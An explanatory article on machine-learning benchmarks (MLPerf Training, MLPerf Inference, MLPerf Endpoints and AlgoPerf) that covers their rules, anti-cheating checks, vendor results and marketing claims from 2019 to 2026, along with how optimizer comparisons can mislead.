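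The short runs can also make large machines look worse than they are. In a 2021 analysis for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Mahmoud Khairy and Tim Rogers of Purdue University examined early results from NVIDIA and Google. Beyond 128 chips the batch size stopped growing, so adding chips left each one with less work. The tests also evaluated the model after every epoch, which researchers do not do in practice. Google's production jobs scaled much better than its MLPerf entries, which led Khairy and Rogers to question how well the tests represented real workloads. Some of the engineering behind record times therefore addresses limits that customers with bigger jobs do not face.

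### Who enters

The v6.0 round of June 2026 had 24 organizations and 95 systems, up from 20 and 65 in the previous round, which MLCommons described as record diversity. Far fewer independent companies designed the chips. NVIDIA counted 19 other organizations that entered with its hardware, and the remaining four (AMD, MiTAC, tiny corp and Vultr) all used AMD chips. Most of the 24 build servers or rent out computing, and their entries compare ways of packaging and connecting two companies' products. In v6.1, 80% of the closed-division entries ran on NVIDIA hardware.

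Google, whose chips are called TPUs, is the main chip designer with a long record in the suite, but it enters selectively. For the third round, in 2020, it used a machine four times as large as in the second, according to *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020). In June 2025 it entered a TPU for only one task, image generation. It sat out the next round, and its June 2026 statement describes DeepSeek-V3 runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's system for connecting chips. In November 2026 it published ten results, some on its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and others on NVIDIA chips (Google, 2026).

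AMD first entered under its own name in June 2025, although other companies had already submitted machines containing its chips. Genkina reports that AMD's MI325X matched NVIDIA's H200 on the Llama 2 task, which put AMD about one generation behind. A year later, AMD described its MI355X as competitive with NVIDIA's B200 on two language tasks, and Oracle ran Flux.1 on 512 AMD chips. These results are some of the most useful in MLPerf for a buyer considering AMD, because NVIDIA's engineers could inspect the code and raise objections.

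Most of the startups that raised money to challenge NVIDIA never gave buyers such a comparison. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova had chips in production but published few or no benchmark results, according to TechInsights' *Where's the AI Competition?*. TechInsights suspected that the reason was weak hardware and unfinished software. Khairy and Rogers suggest instead that a small company benefits more when its engineers work on what customers need than when they tune for MLPerf. Large companies can also spend more on tuning the settings that large batches require, and smaller ones can only partly catch up by borrowing competitors' settings.

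The British startup Graphcore did enter, and its results show the commercial risk. In 2021, its 16-chip system beat an 8-chip NVIDIA server by nearly a minute on one task. That summer, SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* (2021) argued that Graphcore could not make money by selling twice the silicon for almost the same price. Other startups could see that a poor or even middling result would become public. By 2024, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova were turning to inference, partly because the big cloud companies were hard to win as training customers, according to The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* (2024).

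Cost keeps other entrants away from the largest tasks. A record run of Llama 3.1 405B uses only about 965 chip-hours, but the entrant needs 8,192 chips at once, several runs, and engineers who have spent weeks preparing. When that task first appeared, its smallest entry used 512 chips. MLCommons has responded with smaller tasks such as GPT-OSS 20B, which fits on one eight-chip server and covers only part of a full training run. Small entrants do use the smaller tasks. In June 2026, for example, tiny corp, which develops an open-source neural network library, entered a Llama task with its own software on single AMD servers.

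### Did MLPerf make hardware faster?

The argument that MLPerf sped up progress rests mainly on software improvements. Companies had the same machines in the first two rounds, knew exactly which models they would run, and got better performance from those machines within six months. They could also read their competitors' code after each round. Google's engineers wrote in 2020 that the suite was "pushing performance forward", and Shriya Rishab, a co-chair of the training group, says that hardware companies use it to show off how well their systems scale. A company that wants to advertise a good result has a reason to fix whatever slows its system down on the benchmark's tasks.

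This evidence has no comparison group. Training software was young in 2018 and would have improved between rounds anyway, because customers were paying for every wasted hour. The people who credit MLPerf with the gains also run it or enter it. A better test would run models outside the suite on one machine with old and new versions of the software. If those models sped up just as much as MLPerf's, the improvements would be general, although customer demand, rather than MLPerf, could still have caused them. If MLPerf's models sped up much more, tuning for the test would be the likely reason.

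The timing suggests that demand for faster training, more than MLPerf, drove the early improvements in chips. Investors had already put billions of dollars into startups such as Cerebras and Graphcore because training was slow, and large companies had made similar investments. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit numbers combined with tensor cores (circuits built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks) give roughly ten times the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA was selling chips with tensor cores in 2017, the year before MLPerf began. A new processor also takes years to design, so most of the chips in the early rounds were finished or well under way before anyone had seen an MLPerf score.

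Later events fit the same explanation. Google went on to produce its Ironwood chip after a year and a half of entering its own chips in few or no MLPerf tasks. MLCommons also changes the suite to follow the industry. It added language models and image generators after companies had begun spending heavily on them. In November 2025 Kanter described the field as focused on generative AI "to some extent at the expense of other potential applications of AI technology". If the benchmark were directing engineers' work, they would have had as much reason to speed up the older tasks as the newer ones, since both counted equally in the published results.

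MLPerf may still have influenced chip design in smaller ways, by showing architects where existing systems lost time or by giving them confidence in a low-precision number format once models trained with it reached the required quality. It probably had a larger effect on software, especially software for running one job across thousands of chips. But NVIDIA had strong reasons to build Blackwell and Vera Rubin even without a public benchmark, and the gains of 1.4 to 2 times per chip in the latest round probably reflect NVIDIA's spending on those chips more than MLPerf's influence.

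## MLPerf Inference and MLPerf Endpoints

Companies train a model once but run it for as long as customers use it, so inference speed affects the cost of every answer. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that over 100 companies were working on inference chips and about 20 on training chips. The paper introduced MLPerf Inference, a companion to the training suite with similar divisions and availability categories. The first round, in October 2019, drew more than 600 results from 14 organizations.

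In the closed division, all entrants start from the same trained model and compete on how fast their systems answer queries with it. "Fast" can mean a short wait for one user or many answers per second across many users, and a system that is good at one may be poor at the other.

### How the test sends queries

MLCommons provides a program called the load generator, which sends queries to a system, records when each answer arrives and checks whether the run followed the rules. Entrants build everything that produces the answers. The load generator sends queries in several patterns, called scenarios, which imitate different kinds of use.

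| Scenario | How queries arrive | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the previous answer | The time within which the system answers 90% of queries |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput, with no limit on waiting |
| Server | At random moments, like visitors to a website | The highest load the system can handle within a time limit |
| Interactive | At random moments | The same as server, with a tighter limit |

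In 2019, the server latency limit was 15 milliseconds for recognizing an image with ResNet-50 and 250 milliseconds for translating a sentence. At most 1% of image queries and 3% of translations could take longer.

Confirming that only 1% of answers are late takes a long run. If *p* is the required share of answers on time and *m* the acceptable margin of error, then for 99% confidence

queries needed = 2.576² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

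MLPerf set *m* at one twentieth of the share of queries that may be late. With *p* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.0005, the formula gives about 262,700 queries, which the designers rounded up to 270,336. A server answering 10,000 queries a second finishes in about half a minute, but a device answering ten a second would need seven and a half hours. The single-stream scenario, meant for phones and similar devices, therefore required only 1,024 queries.

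Language models produce their answers token by token, so MLPerf limits both the time to the first token and the average time for each later token. MLCommons (2026) gives the limits for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In the server scenario, they are 2 seconds and 80 milliseconds, so a user receives at least 12.5 tokens per second. In the interactive scenario, they are 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens per second. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* lists a limit of 200 milliseconds per token for Llama 2 70B in the 2024 suite, or 5 tokens per second.

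### Why one machine gets several scores

A chip works most efficiently on a batch of queries, because it can load the model's parameters from memory once and use them for the whole batch. In the offline scenario, all the queries are already waiting, so the batches can be large. In the server scenario, the system has to wait for queries to arrive, and the waiting counts toward the time limit. If 4,000 images arrive each second, the limit is 15 milliseconds and the calculation takes 10, the system has 5 milliseconds to collect a batch. On average, 20 images arrive in that time, even if the chip would be most efficient with 200.

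Reddi and colleagues compared the server and offline throughput of 11 systems from the first round. Every system had lower throughput in the server scenario, by 3% to 35% on ResNet-50 and by 39% to 55% on translation. One system lost about half its throughput or more on all three models they examined.

Such uneven losses can reverse a ranking. A machine that handles 10,000 queries per second offline but loses half of that under a time limit drops to 5,000, while one that handles 8,000 offline and loses 10% drops only to 7,200. A buyer who relied on the offline scores would choose the right machine for labeling a photo archive overnight but the wrong one for running a website.

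The differences are just as large on recent systems. In April 2026, NVIDIA reported that a machine with 288 of its GB300 chips running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, 38% less.

The interactive limit forces batches to be even smaller. The chip then spends most of its time loading parameters, and many of its arithmetic circuits sit idle. Speculative decoding uses these idle circuits. A small predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. If the predictor makes three guesses and each has a 70% chance of being right, a pass yields on average 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34, or about 2.5 tokens instead of one.

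MLCommons first standardized this technique in v6.0, for the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test, and specified which predictor entrants must use. Without that rule, a team could train the predictor further on material resembling the test questions. If that training raised the chance of a right guess from 70% to 90%, the yield would rise by 36%, to about 3.4 tokens per pass, but the gain might disappear on other questions.

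### What a compressed model must keep

Reference models in the early suite stored each parameter as a 32-bit number. Entrants usually compress the models to 8 or even 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory and speeds up computation but can make the answers worse. MLPerf generally requires a compressed model to keep at least 99% of the original's accuracy. ResNet-50 classifies 76.46% of images correctly, so a compressed version must reach at least 75.70%. Some tasks also have a stricter version that requires 99.9%.

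Entrants may use a small fixed data set to choose how to round the numbers, but may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy. Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that this ban can be unrealistic, since companies do retrain models before deploying them. They put comparability first, partly because unrestricted retraining would favor companies with large teams.

The original rules also banned storing answers for reuse, because a large machine could have stored the answers to an entire test set. Real services do reuse answers, as Google Translate does for common phrases like "I love you". To catch violations, the organizers run a system on unique queries and then on repeated ones. A system that is much faster on the repeats is probably storing answers. Another check changes the random seed that sets the order of queries, in case an entrant has tuned for the known order.

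Checking proved necessary in the first round, when reviewers found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, including missed accuracy targets and time limits. MLPerf published 166 of the results. Software caught many of the problems, so about three engineers could handle the remaining work.

MLCommons needed different checks for a newer task that uses GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It measures speed on summaries of medical articles, with the model set to reason briefly, and accuracy on hard questions in mathematics, science and programming, with the model set to reason at length. An entrant could exploit this split by using a faster, less accurate configuration for the speed test. MLCommons therefore also runs the science questions in the speed configuration. It also requires the average length of the summaries to be within 10% of the reference program's, because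 a system that cuts its reasoning short finishes sooner.

### The two rounds of 2026

MLCommons published MLPerf Inference v6.0 on April 1, 2026. Five of its eleven tests were new or updated, including the suite's first tests of video generation and of a model that handles both images and text. On September 16 it published v6.1, with a record 30 organizations taking part, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). That round added a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from what it finds. The test times the whole chain of search, re-ranking and writing, whereas earlier tests timed a single model. Another new test runs a coding agent on a small local machine.

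The best-known result from v6.0 is a gain NVIDIA reported for GB300 systems, which first appeared in v5.1 in September 2025. The chips were the same, so the improvement came from software. The table gives tokens per second per chip.

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
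| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

About half of the 2.77-fold gain came from faster processing, and the other half came from meeting the time limits with less loss of throughput. Offline processing became 1.68 times as fast. The server score rose from 50% of the offline score to 82%, which contributes another factor of 1.65 (1.68 × 1.65 ≈ 2.77). NVIDIA credits faster kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, and a better division of work among chips.

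For the same spending on hardware and electricity, producing 2.77 times as many tokens cuts the cost per token by 64%. A customer would have had to buy a new generation of chips to get a gain that large from hardware, so the improvement is valuable if it reaches customers.

The gain is also over a first attempt, since DeepSeek-R1 had joined the suite only in v5.1, and engineers usually find the easiest improvements early. NVIDIA also had no rival chip to beat, because its platform was the only one with DeepSeek-R1 results in v5.1, and AMD still had none in v6.0. Nebius, a cloud company that uses NVIDIA chips, achieved the best server result, so there may have been some competition among NVIDIA's partners. But the largest software gain of the round occurred on a task with no competing chipmaker, which counts against the view that public rivalry drives the improvements.

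### How much of the tuning carries over

The table can't show how much a model outside MLPerf would have gained. Llama 3.1 405B gained less than DeepSeek-R1, possibly because much of the DeepSeek-R1 work was specific to that model. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and dividing such a model among chips raises problems that Llama, which uses all of its parameters, does not have. But Llama was also almost two years old, so engineers had already made many of the improvements available on it. It was in the test suite too, which gave them a reason to tune for it separately.

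A better reason to expect wider benefits is that companies put some of the work into public software. According to Schultz's *What is MLPerf?*, Intel's engineers contribute their MLPerf improvements to PyTorch, a free framework many developers use to build and run models. Anyone running the same type of model on Intel chips then gets the faster code "without lifting a finger". Intel reported gains of 80% on a recommendation task and 22% on a small language model from one MLPerf round to the next.

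Schultz, a communications manager at Intel, gives no measurements of what ordinary users gained. Some gain is plausible, though, because an improvement inside PyTorch works by default, while one in a submission script helps only people who find the script and adapt it. Any gain from the PyTorch changes is limited to models that use the improved operations.

Two results from v6.0 suggest that outsiders can get good performance from public code. Red Hat used vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, on NVIDIA's B200 chip. In the server scenario for the image-and-text model, its result was 50% higher than the best B300 result, so good software probably mattered more there than the newer chip. Nine of AMD's partners got within 4% of AMD's own scores, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, and AMD published step-by-step instructions for reproducing its results. However,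 these partners were running MLPerf's models, and a customer with another model would have to redo some of the tuning. Digital Matters points out that a rented machine runs with stock settings unless someone tunes it.

MLCommons says the suite creates competition that "drives innovation, performance, and energy efficiency" (reprinted in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results*, 2025). The software gains are real, and some are public, but companies selling DeepSeek-R1 by the token had strong reasons to speed it up even without MLPerf. The benchmark's clearest contribution is letting outsiders see a gain of this size, measured under rules that the company did not set alone.

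### Absent rivals and favorable comparisons

An MLPerf record covers only the systems that entered, and some competitors were missing from v6.0. Google submitted its sixth-generation TPU, which competes with NVIDIA's chips, to v5.0 in April 2025 but submitted no TPU to v5.1 or v6.0, as taekim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Google Cloud did take part in v6.0, as one of NVIDIA's 14 partners. The inference specialist Cerebras did not enter v6.0 either.

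The companies that do enter can choose which results to advertise. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each found a way to present v6.0 as a success.

| Claim | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA: record throughput on DeepSeek-R1 | 288 chips, the largest entry so far, on a model AMD did not enter |
| AMD: over a million tokens per second | Up to 94 chips, on two other models |
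| AMD: 119% of B200 performance on Llama 2 70B | The interactive scenario; the figure was 97% in the server scenario |
| AMD: 3.1 times the previous chip | A new chip compared with an old one |
| Intel: up to 1.8 times the previous card | Workstation cards, outside the market where NVIDIA and AMD compete |

All these statements can be true at once. AMD's comparison with the B200 is the most useful because both systems had eight chips. On the same model, AMD's figures were 92% of the newer B300's in the offline scenario, 93% in the server scenario and 104% in the interactive one. So AMD was roughly competitive on Llama 2 70B, and whether it could claim to be ahead depended on the scenario and the rival chip.

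Companies can also choose the number format. In a separate post, AMD reported 2.7 times the throughput of its previous chip on Llama 2 70B, but the new chip used 4-bit numbers and the old one used 8-bit. As with AMD's gain in training, the figure reflects both the new chip and the smaller format.

When taekim's publication asked AMD about DeepSeek-R1 in April, the company said it intended to enter later. It did so in v6.1, and its 512-chip cluster took first place in both the offline and server scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The ranking mostly reflected the size of the machines, since AMD used 1.8 times as many chips as NVIDIA's largest GB300 and GB200 entries, which had 288. The public record probably influenced AMD, because its missing result was visible and journalists asked about it.

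### Why MLCommons built Endpoints

A 2.77-fold gain in six months also showed that results were going out of date between rounds. MLCommons had set its twice-yearly schedule to suit new hardware, but software was now improving faster than the schedule allowed for. In Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026), Kanter, who heads MLPerf, discussed the problem and recalled an executive at a large American bank saying that "no vendor steps in my door without having MLPerf numbers". A buyer who relied on the September scores for DeepSeek-R1 would have badly underestimated what the same machine could do by spring.

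MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons demonstrated in March 2026, accepts results at any time and publishes them continuously. In the older suite, the load generator ran in the same local program as the model. Endpoints instead sends its queries over a network to an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, so it can test a rented cloud service as well as a machine the entrant owns.

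The results also take a new form, a chart that plots throughput against interactivity (the tokens per second that each user receives). Entrants must measure the system at seven or more levels of concurrency (the number of queries it handles at once). As concurrency rises, throughput goes up until the system is full, while interactivity goes down. A buyer can pick the speed users need and compare systems at that speed, so MLCommons doesn't have to define a "server" or "interactive" speed in advance.

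The chart does not draw a smooth line between the points. For a required speed *x*, it credits a system with

*T*(*x*) = the highest throughput at any measured point with interactivity of at least *x*

which produces a curve shaped like a staircase. MLCommons explains that performance can drop suddenly between two points, for example when a machine runs out of memory, so a smooth line could promise speeds that nobody has achieved. Kanter estimates that such lines could misrepresent performance by 20% to 30%.

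Continuous publication has a drawback, which is that companies can now time their results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* lists as a goal that vendors can use results in product launch material. NVIDIA says it led the work within MLCommons to define the benchmark, and The Decoder notes that tests of fast agent services suit the company's newest machines. Endpoints also does not establish the total cost of owning a system, which Kanter said depends on things like local electricity prices and has been hard to standardize.

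### Ten times the throughput per watt

In November 2026 NVIDIA used Endpoints to compare its new Vera Rubin system with GB300. The test used Kimi K3, a large open model built for agents, which work through tasks in many steps and use other software. The benchmark replays coding and office tasks in which the text the model must consider can grow from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000. Koparkar's headline claim is that Vera Rubin delivers more than 10 times the throughput per watt of GB300 "at the same response speed". A footnote in NVIDIA's technical account (2026) gives the details.

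| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 36.8 |
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Queries at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token (90% of queries) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

The division is correct (410 / 36.8 is about 11), but Vera Rubin handled 32 queries per chip and GB300 only one, so the new system could spread the work of loading parameters over much larger batches. It produced 28 times as many tokens per chip while using 2.5 times as much power per chip, which also gives about 11.

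The load differs because NVIDIA compared the systems at their best points where the average user got at least 50 tokens per second. Vera Rubin's point, at 50.4, only just qualifies. If the minimum had been 51, NVIDIA would have had to use another Vera Rubin point, presumably with fewer users and lower throughput, while GB300's point, at 56.2, would still have qualified. Entrants choose where to measure, so they can place a point just above a round number.

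A lower minimum could also change the ratio by letting GB300 serve more users. Suppose, with invented figures, that GB300 had another measured point with 96 queries at once, 45 tokens per second per user and 3,600 tokens per second in total. At the same power, that would be 60 tokens per second per kilowatt. With a minimum of 45, the ratio would fall from 11 to just under 7, unless Vera Rubin also had a better point there. Comparisons near the older system's limit will always favor the newer one, and a minimum that GB300 could not reach at all would make the ratio infinite.

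NVIDIA's own broader figures vary widely. Across Kimi K3 and two other models, it reports 5 to 10 times the throughput per kilowatt. With the same number of queries on both systems, it reports 3 to 5 times the interactivity. In MLPerf Inference v6.1, a system of 72 Vera Rubin chips was 95% faster than GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu. A company serving long agent sessions to users who want quick responses could care most about the largest figure, while one processing documents overnight should expect a gain much closer to a doubling.

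"The same response speed" also overstates how similar the two systems were. Both met the minimum of 50, but GB300's users received tokens about 12% faster and waited half as long for the first one.

It is unclear what the power figures represent. NVIDIA's article uses the term "provisioned power", which normally means the capacity set aside for a machine, but the footnote uses "operating power". If the figures are provisioned power, the ratio describes how many tokens a data center can produce within its power supply, which matters to operators who cannot get more power. It does not describe how much electricity each token uses. In the older suite's power tests, MLCommons accepts only measurements taken at the wall socket.

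When NVIDIA published the claim, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not the Vera Rubin one, which the footnote marks as provisional. In MLPerf Training, competitors inspect the code before anyone sees the results, but here NVIDIA advertised the result while the review was still pending. A later correction would probably reach fewer people than the original headline did. Only an enormous error would reverse Vera Rubin's lead, but the exact factor is much less certain.

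### Tests run by outside firms

Koparkar also cites two rival tests as evidence of Vera Rubin's lead: AgentX, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and AgentPerf, from Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and services. Agreement among independent tests would make the ranking more credible, but Koparkar gives no scores from either test, so readers cannot use them to confirm a factor of 10.

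Another Artificial Analysis test measures answer quality, which throughput figures leave out. A company can make a service faster or cheaper by compressing the model, limiting the length of answers or changing the serving software, but any of these can make the answers worse. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 public services that offered six open models. Artificial Analysis also ran each model itself, using the developer's recommended settings. It tested every service on using software tools, scientific reasoning and finding information in long documents, and scored it as a percentage of the results from its own run of the same model. Providers do not have to submit anything, so they cannot avoid a bad score by declining to take part, as they can with MLPerf.

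Of the 103 services, 24 were less accurate than the reference by more than chance could easily explain. With 95% confidence intervals, about three would fall below by chance even if all of them were as good as the reference. The share that fell below varied by model. All 22 services offering DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, compared with 16 of 26 for GLM-5.3. The worst GLM-5.3 service scored 67% as high as the reference.

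The largest drops in score came from limits on output length, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On GLM-5.3, a limit of 16,384 tokens reduced the score on scientific questions from 63.6% to 7.6%. Other services damaged the instructions that the model sent to software tools, for example by turning a booking ID from text into a number. Compression was not the main cause, as all three services that ran GLM-5.3 Flash in a 4-bit format matched the 8-bit reference.

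Two services offering GLM-5.3 Flash produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and scored about 48% on the scientific questions instead of 55%. At the same tokens per second, such a service finishes its answers sooner, so it would seem faster to customers. MLPerf's rule on answer length for GPT-OSS 120B guards against this shortcut, but only in benchmark entries. A provider can run the tested configuration for MLPerf and a cheaper one for its customers, and only tests of the public service would reveal the difference.

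## AlgoPerf, a test of training algorithms

An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step of training. Most developers of language models have long used AdamW, a member of the Adam family of optimizers. At every step, AdamW changes each parameter *w* as follows:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*) − *η* × *λ* × *w*

The gradient measures how the model's error would change if *w* increased slightly. Here *m* is a running average of recent gradients, *v* is a running average of their squares, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Someone has to choose the learning rate *η*, which sets the step size, and the weight decay *λ*, which pulls parameters toward zero.

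Researchers have announced many optimizers that supposedly halve the number of training steps, which could roughly halve the cost of training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten with claimed speed-ups over AdamW of 1.4 to 3 times, most often 2. Yet they could name only one notable large model, Kimi K2, whose developers had switched from AdamW. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of well over a hundred training methods, most of them published within seven years, and says the vast majority of practitioners never use any of them.

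MLPerf could not show which training methods worked, because its closed division restricts changes to the method and its open division lets the machines and models differ along with the method.

### How a weak baseline creates a speed-up

A baseline is the existing method that a paper compares with its new one. The inventors of the new method usually run both, and they have more reason to tune their own.

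In an invented example, AdamW reaches a target in 100,000 steps with a learning rate copied from an older paper. A new optimizer, after careful tuning, needs 45,000, so its inventors report a speed-up of 2.2. But with a better learning rate, AdamW would have needed only 50,000 steps. The new optimizer itself contributes a factor of 1.1, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from tuning that anyone could have done on AdamW.

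These numbers are realistic. Several optimizer papers had used a training recipe from the GPT-3 paper for their baselines. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

Even honest comparisons with published results can mislead. Dahl and colleagues trained the same image model with AdamW twice, planning one run for 186,666 steps and the other for 233,333. The learning rate shrinks toward the end of the planned run, and the best accuracy usually comes only then. Both runs ended with an error of about 22.7%, so the shorter one was 1.25 times as fast with the same optimizer and settings. Researchers trying to publish the lowest error tend to plan generously long runs, so a later method can seem faster than theirs just because its run was planned to be shorter.

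The range of settings searched also affects the result. Dahl and colleagues searched a narrow range for AdamW and a broad one that contained it, both of which had looked reasonable beforehand. With 20 tries on one image model, the narrow range typically gave an error of 22.0% and the broad range 23.6%.

Weak baselines have misled the field for years at a time. In 2019 the inventors of LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches, reported that it beat Adam at training the language model BERT with batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and got a lower loss than LAMB at a batch size of 32,768 (1.277 against 1.342). Dahl and colleagues describe a similar case with LARS, the large-batch method that MLPerf had added to its rules. They report that an older, generic optimizer trained about as fast once somebody tuned it.

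### What AlgoPerf holds fixed

Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf for a working group of MLCommons. Every entry in the first competition ran on the same type of machine, with eight NVIDIA V100 chips. Entrants wrote only the code that updates the parameters, sets up the optimizer, selects the training examples and chooses the batch size. The organizers supplied the rest, including the models.

Each entry had to train eight models, which AlgoPerf calls workloads. Two classify images, two recognize speech, and the others predict clicks on advertisements, reconstruct MRI scans, predict properties of molecules and translate text. As in MLPerf, timing stops when the model reaches a target on the validation data. To set the targets, the organizers tried 200 settings for each of four standard optimizers, retrained the best combination of optimizer and settings 20 times and took the median result.

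Entrants could choose between two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, they supplied a range of settings, or a list of five, to be used on every workload. The organizers tried five settings on each workload and counted only the fastest run. They did this five times and took the median. Under self-tuning, the organizers did no tuning, and any time an entry spent trying different settings counted as training time. To compensate, it had three times as long to reach the target.

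To discourage entrants from tuning for the eight known workloads, the organizers also prepared variants with small changes, such as a different type of normalization layer. They published the possible variants but randomly chose which ones to use after entries closed. An entry that failed a variant lost its credit for the original workload.

### The performance-profile score

For entry *s* on workload *w*, let *t* be the training time and *r* the ratio of that time to the fastest entry's:

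*r*(*s*, *w*) = *t*(*s*, *w*) / (fastest time on *w*)

The performance profile *ρ* gives the share of the *n* workloads on which the entry comes within a factor *τ* of the fastest, and the score *B* is the average height of that curve between 1 and 4:

*ρ*ₛ(*τ*) = (number of workloads with *r*(*s*, *w*) ≤ *τ*) / *n*

*B*ₛ = (1/3) × ∫₁⁴ *ρ*ₛ(*τ*) d*τ*

A workload adds to the curve from *τ* = *r* onward, so it earns a credit of (4 − *r*)/3. It earns nothing if the entry takes more than four times as long as the fastest or misses the target. The score is the average credit, as in this invented contest between two entries:

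| Workload | Time, entry A | Time, entry B | Credit, A | Credit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 5 hours | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5 hours | 6 hours | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | target missed | 8 hours | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Entry A is faster on three of the four workloads but still clearly loses. This scoring suits a researcher facing an unfamiliar problem, for whom a failed run is expensive. A company that trains only one kind of model would do better to look at the times for that kind of model.

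Scores also depend on who else enters. If a third entry finished workload 1 in half an hour, both A and B would lose all their credit for it, and their scores would fall to 0.50 and 0.71. Scores from different rounds are therefore not comparable, and Dahl and colleagues recommend using the raw times to follow progress from year to year.

### The 2024 competition

The first competition drew 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results for the organizers. The baseline in both contests was NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, which the organizers tuned separately for each set of rules.

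Distributed Shampoo, entered by a team from Meta, won the external-tuning contest with a score of 0.78, against 0.57 for the baseline. Adam scales the step for each parameter separately, whereas Shampoo multiplies a matrix of a layer's gradients by matrices calculated from past gradients, which takes account of how parameters interact. The extra arithmetic makes each step slower, but training took 28% less time on average than with the baseline. The saving ranged from 57% on the molecule workload to 5% on one of the speech models. On one image model, neither Shampoo nor the baseline reached the target reliably.

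Schedule-Free AdamW, from researchers at Meta and Samsung, won the self-tuning contest with a score of 0.85, against 0.82 for the baseline. Most optimizers need the length of the run set in advance so that they can lower the learning rate on schedule. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a running average of the parameters instead. It took only 8% less time than the self-tuning baseline. But on the seven workloads that it and the external-tuning baseline could both train, it took 10% less time than that baseline, which used five machines to try different settings in parallel.

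MLCommons awarded $25,000 to the Shampoo team but gave no prize for self-tuning. Its rules required a second entry, from a team with no ties to the working group's chairs, to beat the baseline, and only one self-tuning entry did.

No entry reached the targets on all eight workloads. Of the attempts at a workload or variant, 37% under self-tuning and 21% under external tuning failed to reach the target within the time limit. The optimizer AdamG missed every target. Two entries based on a learned optimizer, which its developer had trained on small tasks, scored 0.14 and 0.09.

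The hardest workload was ResNet-50 on ImageNet, one of the most studied models in the field. Only one entry reliably trained it to the target. The organizers had set that target with an older optimizer from outside the Adam family, and the successful entry included similar older methods among its settings. That may be why it succeeded, since nearly all the other entries used some version of Adam.

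Scoring took about 49,240 hours on the eight-chip machines, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. Google donated the computing. The organizers also had to build every workload twice, in the programming frameworks JAX and PyTorch, and make the two versions equivalent. For example, the frameworks start a layer's parameters at different random values by default, and PyTorch initially ran one speech model twice as fast as JAX because of specially written GPU code.

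After this work, most of the remaining differences in speed were within 12%. Schedule-Free AdamW ran in PyTorch and its baseline in JAX, and on a single workload the framework alone could make a bigger difference than its 8% advantage. Some workloads ran faster in PyTorch and others in JAX, which reduces the problem, but Shampoo's 28% advantage is much safer evidence of a better algorithm.

The hidden variants mattered little, since ignoring them would have swapped only two entries in the external-tuning ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them and spending the effort on new workloads, though they note that the variants may have discouraged narrow tuning in the first place.

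### The 2026 round

AlgoPerf's next results, from autumn 2026, cover 13 self-tuning entries. By then the organizers had moved to a machine with four A100 chips and added a ninth workload, a small language model. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.57.

An entry using AdEMAMix, a newer optimizer, came second with a score of 0.52, but it was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. This entry phased it in over 500,000 steps, while the workloads last between about 8,000 and 113,000, so the slow average never had any real effect. A version that did use the slow average scored 0.25 and came twelfth.

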